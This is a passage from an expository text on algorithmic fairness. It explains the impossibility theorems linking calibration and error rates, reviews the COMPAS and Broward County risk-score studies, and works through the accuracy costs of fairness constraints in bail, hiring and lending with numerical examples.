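Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were arguing about quantities linked by a simple identity. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool correctly flags p × N × the true positive rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who have the trait. For each person flagged correctly, the tool then flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the (1 − p) × N people without the trait gives

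false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × true positive rate.

Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,200 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.25. In both groups, its PPV is 0.6 and its true positive rate is 0.7. In the first group, 600 people will reoffend. The tool flags 420 of them, along with 280 of the 600 who won't, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group, it flags 210 of the 300 who will reoffend and 140 of the 900 who won't, a rate of 16%. The only way to equalize the false positive rates while keeping PPV and the true positive rate equal across the groups is to eliminate false positives.

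If the error rates were equal, a flag would be a less reliable sign of reoffending in one group than in the other. With a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, 70% of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 44% in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat a flag differently depending on the defendant's group, as the employer did with a passed test.

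In Broward County, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap, but its flags were slightly more often correct for Black defendants, which narrowed it. Critics of ProPublica's analysis thought the cutoff it used, 4, was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found that the error rates were still clearly unequal at that cutoff.

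The gap can be harmful even though it follows from arithmetic. Suppose a flag adds ten months to a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants are flagged 21 percentage points more often than white defendants, so they would serve about two months more on average. Chouldechova warns that a tool can meet a statistical criterion and still have an unequal effect, depending on how courts use it. If a flag led to drug treatment or help finding work instead of a longer sentence, people flagged by mistake might benefit.

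### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% have the trait.
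- People who have the trait get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the trait get the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions are versions of equalized odds for scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof takes a few lines. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the trait. Let y be the average score of people who have the trait and x the average score of those who don't. Then

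p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or equivalently p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x.

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If x is 0 and y is 1, prediction is perfect. Otherwise, the equation's only solution is p = x/(x + 1 − y), so the groups must have the same base rate.

The employer's model shows the conflict when it receives group membership as an input. Its scores of 86%, 73%, 27% and 14% are calibrated. But qualified applicants score 74% on average in group A and 61% in group B, and unqualified applicants score 39% and 26%.

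Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can all hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a judge's own estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend giving up any particular condition.

### Equal base rates are not enough

When base rates are equal, some rule satisfies all three conditions, but it may be useless, such as giving everyone the base rate as a score. A useful rule can still produce unequal error rates, as can happen when a judge knows every defendant's exact risk and detains everyone whose risk is above 25%.

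| Per 1,000 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 800 at 10% | 500 at 10% |
| Higher risk | 200 at 60% | 500 at 30% |
| Base rate | 20% | 20% |
| Detained | 200 | 500 |
| Would reoffend, among those detained | 60% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 350 of 800 (44%) |
| True positive rate | 120 of 200 (60%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

The judge holds everyone to the same standard, and the groups are equally risky on average. Their rates differ because the same total risk is concentrated in fewer people in group A. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. To find out whether a judge applies different standards, one has to look at how he treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. An error rate also counts people far from the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed in each group.

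Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in the Broward County data. They trained their own model to predict violent crime and calculated what would happen if judges applied one threshold to everyone and detained the riskiest 30% of defendants. Judges would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not commit a violent crime, they would detain 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. Base rates also differed. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences.

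A model can have a higher false positive rate for one group even when its scores are just as informative about that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that their model gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% of the time for white defendants. They then made the scores of Black defendants less informative by replacing the scores of low-risk and high-risk people with their average. This lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores were barely better than chance.

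A group's false positive rate can also fall when its members are worse off. Suppose prosecutors begin charging members of group B with minor drug offences. This brings 600 more defendants to court, all low risk. They all go free before trial, and none reoffends. The false positive rate falls from 44% to 25% (350 of 1,400), although the judge still detains everyone he would have detained before.

Unequal evidence creates a further difficulty. In an example by Patty and Penn, men and women are equally likely to be qualified, but a test is more precise for one sex. Some qualified applicants pass, some unqualified applicants fail, and everyone else gets an unclear result, which is no evidence either way. Suppose that half of each sex is qualified, and that the test gives a clear result to 80% of men and 40% of women. An employer who hires everyone with an unclear result will hire all the qualified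 applicants, but also 20% of unqualified men and 60% of unqualified women. An employer who rejects them all will hire no one unqualified, but will hire only 80% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women. Both policies are group-blind, and how much a bad hire costs determines which of them is the most profitable policy.

He can't solve the problem by treating unclear results differently for men and women. Whatever share of applicants with unclear results he hires, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 80 points for men and 40 for women, so he can't equalize both rates between men and women. He also can't make hired men and women equally likely to be qualified while making rejected men and women equally likely to be unqualified. The first requires hiring a smaller share of women with unclear results than of men, and the second requires a larger share. To equalize the error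 rates, he would have to ignore some of the clear results, for example by rejecting men who passed, or find a better test for women.

### What calibration permits

Unequal error rates can arise under a single standard, but calibration isn't a reliable test of fairness either, because a decision-maker can satisfy it while discriminating on purpose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. He detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. In both groups, 20% of defendants reoffend. For Black defendants, he uses prior arrests and other information to distinguish people with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and he detains those at 40%. For white defendants, he ignores this information and gives everyone a score of 20%, which is calibrated and below the threshold.

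The scores are calibrated, because in either group 20% of people with a score of 20% reoffend. But no white defendant goes to jail, even those who would have scored 40% if their record had been counted. Judging loan applicants only by their neighbourhood works the same way, except that the missing information would help the excluded group.

An auditor can't detect this from the scores and outcomes alone, because the information about white defendants might really have been that poor. She also needs to know which inputs were available and whether the model used them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report no evidence that any organization has done this deliberately, but it can also happen through carelessness. Their model predicted somewhat better than COMPAS on the Broward County data, so COMPAS left some useful information unused.

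Calibration also depends on which groups an auditor compares. COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. An auditor could then check narrower groups, such as Black women or young Black women. If calibration had to hold for every possible group, down to a group of one, only perfect predictions would meet that requirement.

### Which criteria does fairness require?

Some researchers conclude from these theorems that every imperfect predictor is unfair in some way. The philosopher Brian Hedden disagrees, arguing in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that none of eleven proposed criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a prediction to be fair.

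His argument uses an imaginary case, with figures simplified here. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads if the label is above 50%. One room has 100 people, 60 with coins labelled 80% and 40 with coins labelled 5%. Another room has 50 people with coins labelled 60% and 50 with coins labelled 40%. On average, half the people in each room will get heads. Among those who get tails, the program will wrongly predict heads for 24% in the first room and 40% in the second. It will miss 4% of the heads in the first room and 40% in the second.

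The program violates every criterion on the list except calibration. But it uses only the labels, treats them the same way in both rooms, and predicts as well as anyone could. If this program is fair, the criteria it violates can't be requirements of fairness. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may still be evidence that something is wrong, and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. So ProPublica's figures were a good reason to investigate COMPAS, even if they did not prove it unfair.

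*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replies that the example leaves out what makes most predictions about people objectionable. Someone can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but nobody can release a defendant repeatedly to see how often he reoffends, so his risk score comes from the behaviour of people who resemble him. Viganò and colleagues think this conflicts with a person's right to be treated as an individual, although other considerations can outweigh that right. Predictions based on other people may therefore have to meet extra conditions to be fair, such as distributing the harm from wrong classifications equally.

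Their reply shows that a fair program for coins doesn't settle what would be fair for people. The reason for choosing equal error rates as the extra condition is less clear. If the complaint is that a court judges a defendant by what others did, the natural remedy is more evidence about him. Equalizing error rates would change how many people in his group are wrongly jailed, but his score would still rest on other people's behaviour.

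Hedden doesn't reject calibration as a requirement of fairness, but other philosophers doubt that fairness always requires it. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't normally regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias when an employer hires without an algorithm. For example, few people would accuse an employer of bias for hiring everyone who passes his uncalibrated test. Lippert-Rasmussen sees little reason to judge algorithms differently. Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) that violating calibration is unfair in some contexts and not in others, so a convincing example from one context doesn't establish a general rule.

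Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker criterion than calibration, called Spanning, that might avoid the conflict. Every calibrated predictor satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Whether this helps depends on why calibration was wanted, and a judge who wants the same score to indicate the same risk for everyone may not be satisfied with Spanning.

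Corbett-Davies and Goel see the theorems mainly as conflicts between flawed criteria. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if necessary, and then treat equally risky people alike. This rule would rightly forbid the official from ignoring information about white defendants. But it assumes that the records are accurate and that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. They accept that different thresholds may be justified when the harms differ. Someone who thinks that wrongly jailing a member of a disadvantaged group does more harm can therefore accept their method and still reject a single threshold.

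### How people judge unequal accuracy

Few studies have asked people what they think of such differences when they know that the groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of two unnamed races. Participants learned how accurate a model was when trained on each race separately, for example 88% for one and 78% for the other. They then rated the fairness of three systems trained on both races: one that was 88% accurate for both, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

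When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that treated the races equally. When the accuracies differed, the system that preserved the difference got the highest average rating. It was clearly preferred to the system that gave everyone the average accuracy and generally, though less conclusively, to the one that gave everyone the higher accuracy. That last preference is surprising, because raising one race's accuracy to 88% would have made nobody worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original accuracies as a reference point.

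Participants' views also depended on how much training data each race had. When the race with more accurate predictions also had three or twenty times as much data, participants did not clearly favour preserving the gap. They favoured it more when that race had less data, perhaps because the gap then seemed to come from the difficulty of the task rather than from neglect in collecting data.

These results fit the idea that people care about the cause of a disparity as well as its size, but they are weak evidence about the public. The team recruited mainly through technical mailing lists and groups, and only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey completed it and passed the checks. Participants saw accuracies instead of base rates. Nobody in the scenario faced jail, so the survey didn't address ProPublica's complaint, which concerned people whom a court might detain because of a false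 alarm.

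## What do fairness constraints require, and what do they cost?

An employer who has settled on one of these criteria can still choose among many rules that satisfy it, and will want the one that best serves his own purposes. The criterion then becomes a *fairness constraint*, a condition that decisions have to meet while the decision-maker maximizes accuracy, profit or some other goal.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues put the problem in this form for bail, and it carries over to hiring. Suppose a hire who succeeds is worth 1 to the employer, a hire who fails is worth nothing, and every hire costs him c. Someone whose probability of success is p then brings in p − c on average. With no constraint, he hires everyone for whom p is above c. Under demographic parity, he has to

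maximize the sum of (p − c) over everyone he hires,

subject to: share hired from group A = share hired from group B.

### Why the best rule has two thresholds

As with the master's admissions, the best rule selects the people in each group who are most likely to succeed, so it has a separate threshold for each group. The two thresholds will differ unless the groups' probabilities of success happen to match.

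The same is true when the constraint is equal false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove it by showing how to improve on any other rule. Suppose a court detains ten people who each have a 20% risk of committing a violent crime, and releases sixteen people from the same group whose risk is 50%. Eight of the ten would not have offended. If the court instead releases the ten and detains the sixteen, it still detains eight people who would not have offended, so the false positive rate stays the same, but it detains eight future offenders instead of two. The court can keep making such exchanges until everyone it detains in the group is riskier than everyone it releases, which is a threshold rule. The proof also covers looser constraints that let the two groups' rates differ by a fixed amount.

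If a court uses a different risk threshold for each group, it will release one person and detain another with the same risk because they belong to different groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that race-specific thresholds for bail would trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply under the Constitution.

### The price of closing a gap

Take 1,000 applicants from each group, and let each hire cost 0.5 units. In group A, the probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In group B, they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the employer hires 500 people from group A and 375 from group B, and gains 181 units.

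To find the best rule under parity, he can replace the constraint with a charge on the gap. For groups of equal size, he maximizes

average value per applicant in A + average value per applicant in B − λ × (share hired from A − share hired from B).

λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Each hire from group A now carries a penalty of λ, and each hire from group B carries a bonus of λ, so his threshold becomes 0.5 + λ for group A and 0.5 − λ for group B. He hires a share of 0.5 − λ of group A and 0.375 + 1.25λ of group B. These shares are equal when λ is about 0.056, which gives thresholds of about 0.556 for group A and 0.444 for group B.

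The multiplier is the implicit rate at which he gives up units for parity. At parity, his last exchange is to turn away someone from group A with a 55.6% chance of success and hire someone from group B with a 44.4% chance, which loses him 0.11 units. A designer who insists on parity treats that exchange as worth making, whether or not anyone has put a number on it.

| Constraint | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Hired from A | Hired from B | Value lost |
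|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 500 | 375 | 0 |
| B's rate at least four-fifths of A's | 0.511 | 0.487 | 489 | 392 | 0.09% |
| Gap cut by half | 0.528 | 0.472 | 472 | 410 | 0.5% |
| Parity | 0.556 | 0.444 | 444 | 444 | 1.9% |

The first corrections cost the employer little because they affect people close to the threshold. Someone with a 50% chance of success brings in, on average, exactly what he costs, so changing the decision about him loses nothing. As the thresholds move apart, each further change affects people the employer was more certain about, so it costs more than the one before. The total loss therefore grows with the square of the correction, and halving the gap costs a quarter as much as closing it.

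For the same reason, closing a large gap loses a lot of value. If group B's probabilities ran only from 0 to 0.6, the single threshold would select 17% of the group, compared with 50% of group A. Parity would then reduce the total value by 15.6%. The employer would hire 375 people from each group, and those from group B would on average bring in less than they cost. The loss also depends on the size of the groups. If group B had its original probabilities but made up only a tenth of applicants, parity would reduce the total value by about 0.5%. The employer would raise group A's threshold only slightly, to 0.51, and lower group B's to 0.41.

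Small corrections reduce accuracy only slightly if there are people near the threshold, but not otherwise. In the original hiring example, where the test is pass-or-fail and both kinds of error are equally bad, nobody is near the threshold. The employer hires 56 people from group A and 44 from group B. To equalize these numbers, he can turn away twelve people from group A who passed, hire twelve from group B who failed, or combine the two. Each change, including the first, adds 0.71 errors on average, and the twelve together lower accuracy from 80% to about 76%.

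All of these figures take people's qualifications as given, although a quota can also change how many people choose to qualify.

### Before, during or after training

A designer can impose a fairness constraint on the data, on the training or on the finished model. Lin and Booth (2026) sort existing methods the same way in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. Relabelling and reweighting change the data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe another method, which replaces each person's risk score with their rank within their own group. A Black defendant who is riskier than 90% of Black defendants is then treated the same as a white defendant who is riskier than 90% of white defendants. Applying one threshold to these ranks detains the same share of each group, which is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each group's original scores. This is the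 best rule for parity only if the designer converts the final risk score. Converting the inputs one by one generally gives a worse rule.

During training, a designer can add a penalty on the gap to the loss. Usually the designer picks a weight for the penalty, trains the model, checks the gap and tries another weight. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, point out that this trial and error becomes unmanageable with several requirements. In their method, the designer sets the size of the gap and the algorithm finds the weight, raising it after each round in which a gap remains. In the example with two uniform distributions, if the weight rises by a fifth of the remaining gap each time, it goes from 0 to 0.025, then 0.039, then 0.046, and approaches 0.056. For a large model the search is only approximate, but Barthakur and Chamon prove how close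 it comes, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a second way to intervene during training. An opposing model is trained to predict each person's group from the main model's predictions, and the main model is penalized whenever the opposing model is right.

Both kinds of method require access to the data or the training. A company that buys its model from a vendor often lacks that access, but it can still adjust the model's output. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published the best-known method for doing so in 2016. It calculates the true and false positive rates that every possible threshold would produce in each group. Choosing randomly between two thresholds can also produce any combination of rates in between. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true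 and false positive rates, so the method picks the combination with the lowest expected loss among those both groups can reach. If only the true positive rates have to match, one threshold per group is enough and no random choice is needed.

The lottery matters when the evidence is better for one group. Suppose 80% of qualified applicants pass a test in both groups, but 20% of the unqualified pass in group A and 40% in group B. With the hiring example's base rates, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, the best pair of rates that both groups can reach is group B's. To match it in group A, the employer has to ignore the test for a random third of the group and hire four-fifths of those people by lot. He still hires 48 qualified members of group A, but 16 unqualified ones instead of 8. This doesn't directly help anyone in group B, but it gives the employer more reason to pay for a better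 test for that group, because the poor one now leads to more bad hires in group A too.

Adjusting the output in this way requires knowing each new person's group, and American law often forbids using it. Lin and Booth propose a method for data that doesn't record people's groups. It estimates each person's group from the other inputs, then removes the part of every input that this estimate can predict. The method depends on a good estimate, so it is least reliable when the inputs are weak proxies for group.

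### What constraints would cost in Broward County

The best-known estimate of how much fairness constraints worsen outcomes in practice comes from the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on 3,377 Black and white defendants who had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or stayed free for two years without such an arrest. They trained a risk model without race as an input. For each constraint, they looked for the race-specific thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They repeated the calculation on 100 random splits of the data.

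| Constraint | Detainees who would go free under a single threshold | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Without a constraint, 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants would be detained. Closing that gap would mean releasing roughly 170 of about 1,000 detainees and instead detaining people who are more likely to stay out of trouble. The last constraint in the table requires the fewest such replacements because it allows any difference associated with prior convictions. If a court accepted every input as a legitimate reason for a difference, the constraint would not change any decisions.

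The increases are relative to the violent crime that released defendants would commit under the single threshold, not to all violent crime in the county. They also assume that 30% of defendants are still detained. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention several ways to keep one threshold while reducing the harm to people who would not have offended. A court could collect better evidence, raise the threshold for everybody, or replace jail with supervision in the community. The researchers call their measure of value "immediate" because it leaves out long-term effects, such as those of detention on a neighbourhood.

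### Is the loss real if the records are biased?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that such estimates measure errors by who was arrested, not by who committed a crime. If the police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones, a constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests may make it better at predicting crimes.

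Changing the example with uniform distributions shows that the argument is sound. Suppose supervisors fail to record one in five of group B's successes, evenly across the group, so that its true probabilities run from 0 to 1, just like group A's. According to the records, parity still lowers the value by 1.9%. It actually raises the value by 2%, because the single threshold was excluding people from group B whose true chance of success was as high as 62%. The loss is real if the records are correct, and parity makes no difference to the value if they omit about one in ten of group B's successes. A designer therefore has to know how biased the records are to determine whether the constraint lowers the value, and can't learn this from the records themselves. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little.

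Their evidence of bias is strong for drug offences. Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. But the Broward County estimates use arrests for violent crime, where the evidence conflicts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matches reports from victims and from offenders themselves. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite other studies that find no higher rate of violent offending among Black people after accounting for conditions such as poverty and neighbourhood crime. Both findings can be true, because poverty may explain a difference in offending that a model predicting who will offend would still detect. So the objection probably reduces the 4% to 9% estimate by less than it would reduce one based on drug arrests.

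Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate the bias in COMPAS itself. Black people received scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, which the article compares to an 11% racial gap that an earlier study found in pretrial detention. The comparison supports their case only weakly, because they write that they took criminal history into account, but the variables they list include age, sex, marital status and custody status and no count of earlier offences. They also found that a model trained on COMPAS scores widened the racial difference in the data. By their calculation, Black people's rate of favourable predictions was 48% of everyone else's in the data and 38% in the model's output. A model can widen a gap in this way without any new prejudice. If 60% of one group and 40% of another are qualified, and a model knows only which group each person belongs to, the most accurate yes-or-no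 prediction is yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second.

In their main experiment, they trained models under fairness constraints and compared the results with records of who reoffended within two years. The article defines a "positive" prediction as high risk in one place and low risk in another. The counts fit the second definition, which implies that 35% of the people reoffended, close to the share in the corrected ProPublica data. The results below use that definition and cover the 1,244 people in the test.

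| | Ordinary model | Model closest to parity | Ordinary model, second run | Equalized-odds model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people rated high risk | 35% | 2% | 48% | 25% |
| Other people rated high risk | 13% | 1% | 22% | 10% |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (of 441) | 210 | 20 | 290 | 180 |
| Correct ratings | 74% | 66% | 77% | 76% |

The model closest to parity rates 98% of people as low risk. Giving everyone that rating would be correct 65% of the time. The model treats the groups equally because it barely distinguishes between people, and a court could achieve the same equality by abolishing the tool. The model is therefore not comparable to a rule that still detains 30% of defendants.

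The equalized-odds model is more useful evidence. Its accuracy is almost unchanged, and far fewer people wrongly receive a high-risk rating. But it misses 110 more reoffenders, and it doesn't satisfy equalized odds, since it identifies 49% of Black reoffenders and 28% of other reoffenders. It rates about half as many people high risk as the ordinary model does, and raising the threshold for everybody would have had a similar effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the constraint has no drawbacks. The case for that claim depends on the argument about arrest records, which is only as strong as the evidence of bias in arrests for the crime in question.

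### One method on eight tasks

Estimates from a single county may not hold elsewhere. Narla applied one method, group-specific thresholds from the software package Fairlearn, to eight prediction tasks, including reoffending, income, bar exams, loans, medical care and school grades. Two of the eight used the same law-school records. For the five tasks where the change in accuracy could be calculated, it ranged from a slight improvement, for one reoffending model, to a loss of 15.9 percentage points. On the law-school data, three models each closed at least 95% of a roughly 34-point gap between racial groups. One of them lost 1 point of accuracy, and the other two lost about 15.

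The fairness constraints explain only part of these losses, as Narla acknowledges. The original models aimed for accuracy, but the software chose thresholds that maximized *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a model gets right. Suppose 90% of students pass the bar exam. A model that predicts a pass for everyone is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. A model that correctly identifies three-quarters of those who pass and three-quarters of those who fail has a balanced accuracy of 75%, and is right 75% of the time. Changing the goal lowers accuracy by 15 points in this example, even without a fairness constraint. Separating the two effects would require models that maximized balanced accuracy without a constraint, which the study did not include.

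The same change of goal distorted one of the apparent successes. Without the constraint, a model for consumer loans predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers in any wealth quarter, but 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter as for the richest. With the constraint, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, which made the rates almost equal. In reality, 20% of borrowers defaulted. A lender who relied on the new predictions would turn away many more poor borrowers than before.

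The constraint was most useful where the gap was large. Among 14 combinations of task and model with a gap above 20 points, it narrowed the gap in 9. Most of the exceptions came from tiny groups. The test data on reoffending included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the gap between the highest and lowest group depended on them. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people raises the count to 13 of 14. Where the gap started below 5 points, the constraint widened it in three cases out of four. For farm loans, one model's gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A designer should measure the gap first, in groups large enough to give a reliable figure, and again on new data after applying the constraint.

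### Can a different model avoid the trade-off?

Emily Black and her colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that a company can often reduce its model's disparate impact without giving up any accuracy. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, the argument starts from the finding that almost any prediction problem has many equally accurate models. These models make mistakes on different people, so some have less unequal effects than others. When a company's model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller impact probably exists, and Black and her colleagues think the company should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for it.

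This is consistent with the proof that a constraint reduces the gain, because the proof compares the best rule under the constraint with the best possible rule, and few real models are that good. In the example with uniform distributions, the best rule gains 181 units and the best rule under parity gains 178. An employer whose current model gains 175 could switch to the parity rule, which would close the gap and gain 3 more units. Once he has the best model that his data allow, he can't close the gap without giving up some of the gain. To find out how often companies have room to improve, someone has to test their models case by case.

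*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) develops a statistical test for whether an algorithm can be made both fairer and more accurate. The test addresses the last step of an American disparate-impact case, where the claimant has to point to a less discriminatory alternative. The analyst builds an alternative model on one part of the data and compares it with the company's model on the rest. The alternative has to be more accurate for both groups and have a smaller gap between them, by margins too large to put down to chance.

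A single random division of the data can give a lucky result, and a claimant could keep redividing the data until one does. The test therefore repeats the procedure several times and uses the median result, with a stricter standard of proof. Auerbach and colleagues prove that this makes the test harder to manipulate.

They tried it on the hospital model that predicted cost instead of illness, using data on 48,784 patients. They measured accuracy by the average number of chronic conditions that the patients a model selected had in the following year, and unfairness by the difference in that average between Black and white patients. Their alternative model predicted the number of conditions directly. Both models selected 3% of patients and did not use race. The results below are averages over five divisions of the data.

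| Chronic conditions per selected patient | Hospital's model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| White patients | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Difference | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The alternative was better in all three respects in every division. Based on the data, the hospital could reduce the difference by as much as 68% without losing accuracy for either group.

That result is clear, but the hospital's model was easy to beat because its designers had trained it to predict cost and the test judged it by illness. If the hospital had defended the model as a predictor of cost, the same alternative would have looked worse, because models trained on illness identify less of the spending. The study therefore shows that a company with the wrong target can do better on every count, but not that equally accurate alternatives exist for a model that already predicts the right thing well. The test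 also can't prove that no alternative exists, because the analyst may not have searched well enough.

### Who bears the cost?

Someone is worse off whether or not a decision-maker adopts a fairness constraint. In the hiring example with uniform distributions, the employer loses 3.5 units under parity, 56 members of group A miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got, and 69 members of group B gain jobs. The employer's objective includes only his own loss, and would include the applicants' gains and losses only if somebody gave them a weight.

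In Broward County, demographic parity would require a lower threshold for white defendants and a higher one for Black defendants. The court would then detain some white defendants whose risk is too low for detention under a single threshold, and release some higher-risk Black defendants it would otherwise detain. The extra violence would also have victims, though the study doesn't show who they would be. Under the single threshold, the main burden falls on Black defendants who would not have committed a violent crime. The court would detain them more than twice as often as their white counterparts. At the hospital, switching to predicting illness mainly harms healthier white patients, who lose their places to sicker people.

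Mortgage lending is different because the decision-maker takes the financial risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe a 2023 study, which one of them co-wrote, of a model trained on American mortgage applications from 2019. A fairness constraint cut the difference in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 points to 1.5. The model approved 12,494 Black applicants instead of 4,722, and it also approved 6% more of the others. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, and the false positive rate more than quadrupled. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest that lenders would bear the cost of these errors. But the model predicted lenders' decisions, not repayment, so the false positives are applicants whom lenders had turned down, and nobody knows how many would have repaid. Lenders would make money if most of them repaid, but if many defaulted, lenders would lose money and some of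 the new borrowers would lose their homes.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai want to make the companies that supply such models liable for discriminatory results, and to require them to show that their target and data are adequate. They argue that people whom a model wrongly rates as high risk now bear the harm from its mistakes, which only the supplier can correct. Liability would give the supplier a reason to look for a better target or a less discriminatory model before anyone has to choose between accuracy and equal treatment.

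## Can values beyond accuracy be written into the objective?

A fairness constraint tells a lender what pattern his decisions must show, such as equal approval rates, and leaves him to make as much profit as he can within it. He could instead start from what a loan is worth to everyone it affects, and approve the loans that do more good than harm. Economists write such an objective as a weighted sum:

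total value = sum, over everyone affected, of (welfare weight × expected effect of the decision on that person).

A person's *welfare weight* is how much a benefit to them counts in the objective. A lender who maximizes only profit gives himself a weight of 1 and his applicants 0.

### What a loan is worth

Suppose the lender earns 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when one defaults. The loan leaves a borrower 2 units better off if he repays and 3 units worse off if he defaults, perhaps because he loses his car and his credit record. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected effect of a loan is 5p − 4 on the lender and 5p − 3 on the borrower.

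| Chance of repaying | Effect on the lender | Effect on the borrower | Total if the borrower's weight is 1 | Total if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | +0.10 | +1.10 | +1.20 | +2.30 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.50 | +1.25 |
| 68% | −0.60 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 55% | −1.25 | −0.25 | −1.50 | −1.75 |

A lender who cares only about profit approves only the first applicant. If he gives borrowers a weight of 1, he approves two applicants, and with a weight of 2 he approves three. If he gives members of group A a weight of 1 and members of group B a weight of 2, he approves an applicant with a 68% chance of repaying only if she belongs to group B.

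The lender never lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is below 60%, however high the weight, because such a loan would on average hurt the borrower. Demographic parity sets no such minimum, so if few members of a group are likely to repay, equal approval rates can require loans that leave the people who get them worse off.

Weights and constraints also respond differently when the facts change. In the hiring example from the last section, the chances of success ran evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B, and under parity the employer hired about 444 people from each. He would hire the same people without parity if he had the same total number of places and counted each success in group B as 1.25 successes. If group B's chances ran only up to 0.6, he would hire 524 people from group A and 365 from group B using this weight, but still equal numbers under parity. The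 numbers change under the weight because it fixes how much he will sacrifice to hire someone from group B, which parity lets vary.

### Does a preference for equity change the prediction?

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) studies a *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who wants whatever is best for society. A government agency that does its own hiring comes close. The planner has a fixed number of places and fills them to maximize the sum of the admitted people's outcomes, each multiplied by a welfare weight. If she wants more equity, she gives the disadvantaged group a higher weight. She first predicts each person's outcome, then applies a decision rule to the predictions.

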